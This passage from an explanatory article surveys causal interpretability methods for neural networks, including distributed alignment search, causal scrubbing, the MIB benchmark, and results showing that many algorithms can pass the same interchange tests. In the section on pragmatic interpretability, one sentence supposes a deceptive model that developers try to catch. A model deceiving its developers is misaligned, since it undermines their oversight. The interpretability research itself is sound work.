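If the two match for every possible pair, h plays the same causal role in the network as S does in the algorithm. A network can perform a task perfectly and still have low interchange accuracy for a particular algorithm, because it may compute the right answers in another way.

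Finding the alignment is the hard part because any group of activations could correspond to S. The Stanford researchers call the number of possibilities astronomically large, and they use probes and feature attribution to find promising candidates. Developers who control the training can avoid this search with interchange intervention training. They choose the alignment first, then train the network to match the algorithm's answers both on ordinary inputs and after swaps.

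### Distributed alignment search

A variable might not have an activation of its own. Suppose the adding network instead computes h₁ := S + c and h₂ := S − c, and outputs h₁. The activations are (6, 0) for the base input (1, 2, 3) and (15, 3) for the source input (4, 5, 6). Copying h₁ from the source run gives an output of 15, and copying h₂ leaves the output at 6, so neither activation passes the test for S.

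Intervening on combinations of the two activations works better. Their sum is always 2S and their difference is always 2c. If the researcher replaces the base run's sum with the source run's sum of 18 and keeps the base run's difference of 6, h₁ becomes 12 and h₂ becomes 6. The output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such combinations by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a formal account of the method, which works as follows:

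1. Decide how many coordinates will represent each variable.
2. Multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects them without stretching them.
3. Replace the coordinates for S with those from the source run, reverse the rotation and let the network finish.
4. Adjust W to make the algorithm's answer more probable, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

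Only W changes during training, and the network's own weights stay fixed.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis about the network is correct. If h carries only a + b, its value for (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its value for any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), replaces h with its value from (3, 0, 8), and expects the output to stay at 6. If h carried b + c instead, the output would be 1 + 8 = 9.

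The full method makes such replacements throughout the network. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can receive values from any input. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

This test tends to pass hypotheses that include too much detail. If a researcher claims that h carries a, b and c separately, only inputs with the same three numbers are interchangeable. The replacement then changes nothing, so the hypothesis passes regardless of what h carries.

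### Results on a shared benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares methods of this kind on four tasks and five language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks. One track tests methods for finding the circuit behind a task, with a score that reflects how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The other tests methods for finding where the model represents a given variable, by intervening on that variable and checking whether the output changes as expected.

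The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect or learned which components to leave out. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than the network's own neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search in one respect, because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without any information about which variable will be tested. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that autoencoder features will match an algorithm's variables without further work.

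*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a later competition on the same benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. They located variables substantially better with methods that used non-linear functions.

### Several algorithms can pass the same tests

Even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't single out one algorithm. A network could have a hidden layer that holds the inputs, h₁ := a, h₂ := b and h₃ := c, and output their sum. If S = a + b is aligned with h₁ and h₂ together, every interchange intervention succeeds. For example, copying both activations from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But aligning b + c with h₂ and h₃, or a + c with h₁ and h₃, also gives perfect accuracy. The network adds all three numbers in a single step, so it follows none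 of these two-step algorithms.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass such tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, as in the loan model with two tick-boxes. They searched in two directions:

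- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is gone. They found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.
- Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 alignments, including some for each algorithm.

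Some of these explanations may differ very little. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits can differ by a single connection. But the two algorithms they tested are real alternatives, because each computes different intermediate values. They tested only these two of the 56 algorithms that their search rules allow.

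Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. This fits the idea that a network with more tasks has less spare capacity.

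A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a large language model this way. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but they argue that anyone who thinks it does should show why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of such ambiguity. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the data equally well, and researchers can reduce it by restricting the kinds of explanation they allow. Overdetermination means that several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. For overdetermination, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions. However, if the network really has several such mechanisms, several explanations may be true at once.

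More targeted interventions would also help with the one-step adder. Overwriting h₁ alone changes a, and overwriting h₂ alone changes b, so the hidden layer has not yet combined a and b into one number. This counts against the claim that the network computes S there.

### Alignments without limits

Distributed alignment search can only rotate or reflect activations. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for the task then passes every interchange test on the network, provided that:

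1. the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
2. different inputs produce different activations at every layer
3. at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it
4. the network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps
5. the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough alignment function can extract the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, the function must turn a new combination of values back into activations. It can be constructed to produce activations that make the later layers output the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The alignment function therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

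Sutter and colleagues also found such alignments by training. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. With a flexible non-linear alignment, interchange accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear alignments came close to 100% only after full training.

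The choice of alignment also affected where a variable appeared to be. A smaller network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear alignments became much less accurate in its third layer, but non-linear ones were nearly perfect in every layer. The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but training may not find it. For one other algorithm, interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of alignment tested, which the paper attributes to an alignment function that was too small.

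### Restricting the alignment and testing on new data

One response is to allow only linear alignments. This excludes the functions that can carry out an algorithm by themselves, which explains why linear alignments did poorly on untrained models. But it assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they encode some concepts non-linearly. If a linear search fails, the network may lack the variable or encode it non-linearly.

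The competition results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Non-linear methods may have found variables that linear ones miss, or they may have benefited from more expressive alignments. Running the same method on a randomised copy of each model would help distinguish these possibilities.

A linear restriction doesn't stop several algorithms from passing, either. In the one-step adder, the researcher can align S without a rotation, and all three two-step algorithms still get perfect scores.

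Researchers can also test an alignment on new data. The alignment in the theorem may depend on exact knowledge of every input, and Sutter and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee success on unseen inputs. But ordinary held-out data is not a strict enough test, because in their experiments models with random weights still reached 100% accuracy on new examples with the same structure as the training examples. A stricter test would use different sentence patterns or subject matter. This relies on the assumptions that the researcher can choose changes that would expose a false alignment and that a network's real variables would stay in the same place when the inputs change.

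Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every component of the network, or give causal evidence for leaving one out. They doubt that preferring simple explanations is enough, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different algorithm for having one extra neuron.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers identify which of Pearl's three levels a claim belongs to and check that their evidence reaches it. These examples follow their scheme:

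| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on layer 12 predicts sentiment with 92% accuracy | Sentiment is decodable from layer 12 | Layer 12 computes sentiment |
| Patching an attention head changes which name a model gives | The head affects the name under the tested conditions | The head is the mechanism for choosing names |
| On one prompt, a different activation would have changed the answer | The answer to that prompt depended on the activation | The same is true of other prompts |

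They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often a claim's wording suggests more than its method can establish. They assigned a level to the method and to the wording, and recorded a gap if the wording's level was higher. Probing counted as observational and activation patching as interventional, while expressions such as "encodes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap. It was usually one level, but 12.4% of claims had a gap of two. The typical gap came from describing an activation patching result as "the circuit".

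The 53.5% figure is uncertain for several reasons. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications under human oversight. When seven models, including Opus, classified the claims again with fixed instructions, they found gaps in 34% to 66% of them. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement), below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The researchers chose papers to cover the main types of method but did not formally stratify the sample. They also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". When they stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or the word "the", the share fell to 47%.

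The pilot and its checklist also define the levels inconsistently. The pilot classifies "encodes" as counterfactual, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If a researcher trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a property, the claim would pass the checklist but be rated two levels above its evidence in the pilot. Interchange interventions count as interventional in the pilot but as counterfactual in the checklist.

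Joshi and colleagues say the pilot measures how readers could understand a claim, not whether the underlying finding is correct. The pilot is a reason to write more precisely, but it doesn't show that half of the field's results are unreliable.

### Rerunning a network and naming its variables

Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching performs only the middle step of the standard three-step counterfactual calculation, changing the activations, because it lacks the structural model that the other two steps need.

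A researcher can compute counterfactuals for a deterministic network by rerunning it on the same input with new activations, just as an auditor can rerun a loan application with a new income. This works because the program is itself a structural model, and its only outside influence is the input, which the researcher has recorded. If the network chooses words at random, the researcher must also save the random numbers. Joshi and colleagues list "when does activation patching coincide with a counterfactual?" as an open question. In a deterministic network, the two always coincide when the researcher overwrites specified activations and keeps the input the same.

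Rerunning the network with a component ablated can also show whether that component was necessary for one particular answer. The researcher can let backup components respond to the ablation or hold them at their original values, but has to choose, because the two reruns test different counterfactuals.

The objection is much stronger when the counterfactual concerns a variable in an algorithm. Suppose a network has separate activations for a, b and c. It outputs their sum when a is at most 5, and their sum plus 10 when a is larger. For the input (1, 2, 3), what would the output have been if S = a + b had been 9? Setting the activations for a and b to 4 and 5 gives 12. Setting them to 9 and 0 gives 22. Both reruns compute the network's output exactly, but the question doesn't specify which one to perform.

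The same difficulty arises if someone asks whether a chatbot would have refused a request had it recognised the request as harmful. The researcher can change any activation and rerun the chatbot, but must first know which change corresponds to recognising harm. This requires an alignment, and more than one may pass the tests.

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Sander Beckers shows that some counterfactuals about language models are testable even if nobody saved the random numbers. Suppose a model answers yes to each of two prompts half the time, and it has just answered yes to the first. The probability that it would have answered yes to the second prompt instead is 100% if the hidden random number affects both answers in the same way, and 0% if it affects them in opposite ways. The records fit both possibilities.

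Beckers avoids this problem by treating the sampling as truly random. The answer to the first prompt then carries no information about what the model would have said to the second, so the probability is 50%. In general, if the model gave output y to prompt x, then for any different prompt x*:

P(y* if the prompt had been x* | x, y) = P(y* | x*)

An auditor can estimate the right-hand side by sending the model the other prompt many times, so the three levels can coincide for a language model.

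The result doesn't settle the dispute about activations, because Beckers considers only changes to the prompt, not interventions on the model's inner workings. It also assumes that sampling is truly random, but computers normally use pseudo-random numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value. Someone who had saved those numbers could work out what this particular run would have produced with a different prompt, and the answer would be a definite yes or no.

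### Does a useful method need to find the mechanism?

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability research should be pragmatic. As Joshi and colleagues describe the proposal, researchers should choose tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. They should judge a method by its results on those tasks, not by internal measures such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. On this view, a method that helps developers catch a deceptive model is valuable even if nobody knows which algorithm the model uses.

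The pragmatic view makes non-uniqueness less troubling. Méloux and colleagues point out that if an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, several can be good enough. When critics said that distributed alignment search activates dormant pathways, its defenders similarly replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task means little unless it rules out mechanisms that would do well on the task but fail at the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which have failed when the data changed. A pragmatist can answer that developers should include changed data in their tests, which doesn't require identifying a mechanism. But developers can't test every situation in advance, so they need a reason to expect good results to continue, and knowing the mechanism could provide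 one. Joshi and colleagues have not yet shown that their framework gives developers such a reason in practice, and they leave for future work whether it predicts failures before they happen.

How much detail a researcher needs also depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with a representation that mixes concepts, that steering requires the related concepts to be separate from the rest, and that editing knowledge requires each element to be separate. In the one-step adder, an engineer who only wants to raise or lower the total can treat a + b as a single variable, but one who wants to remove the influence of b and keep that of a needs to know that the network stores a and b separately.
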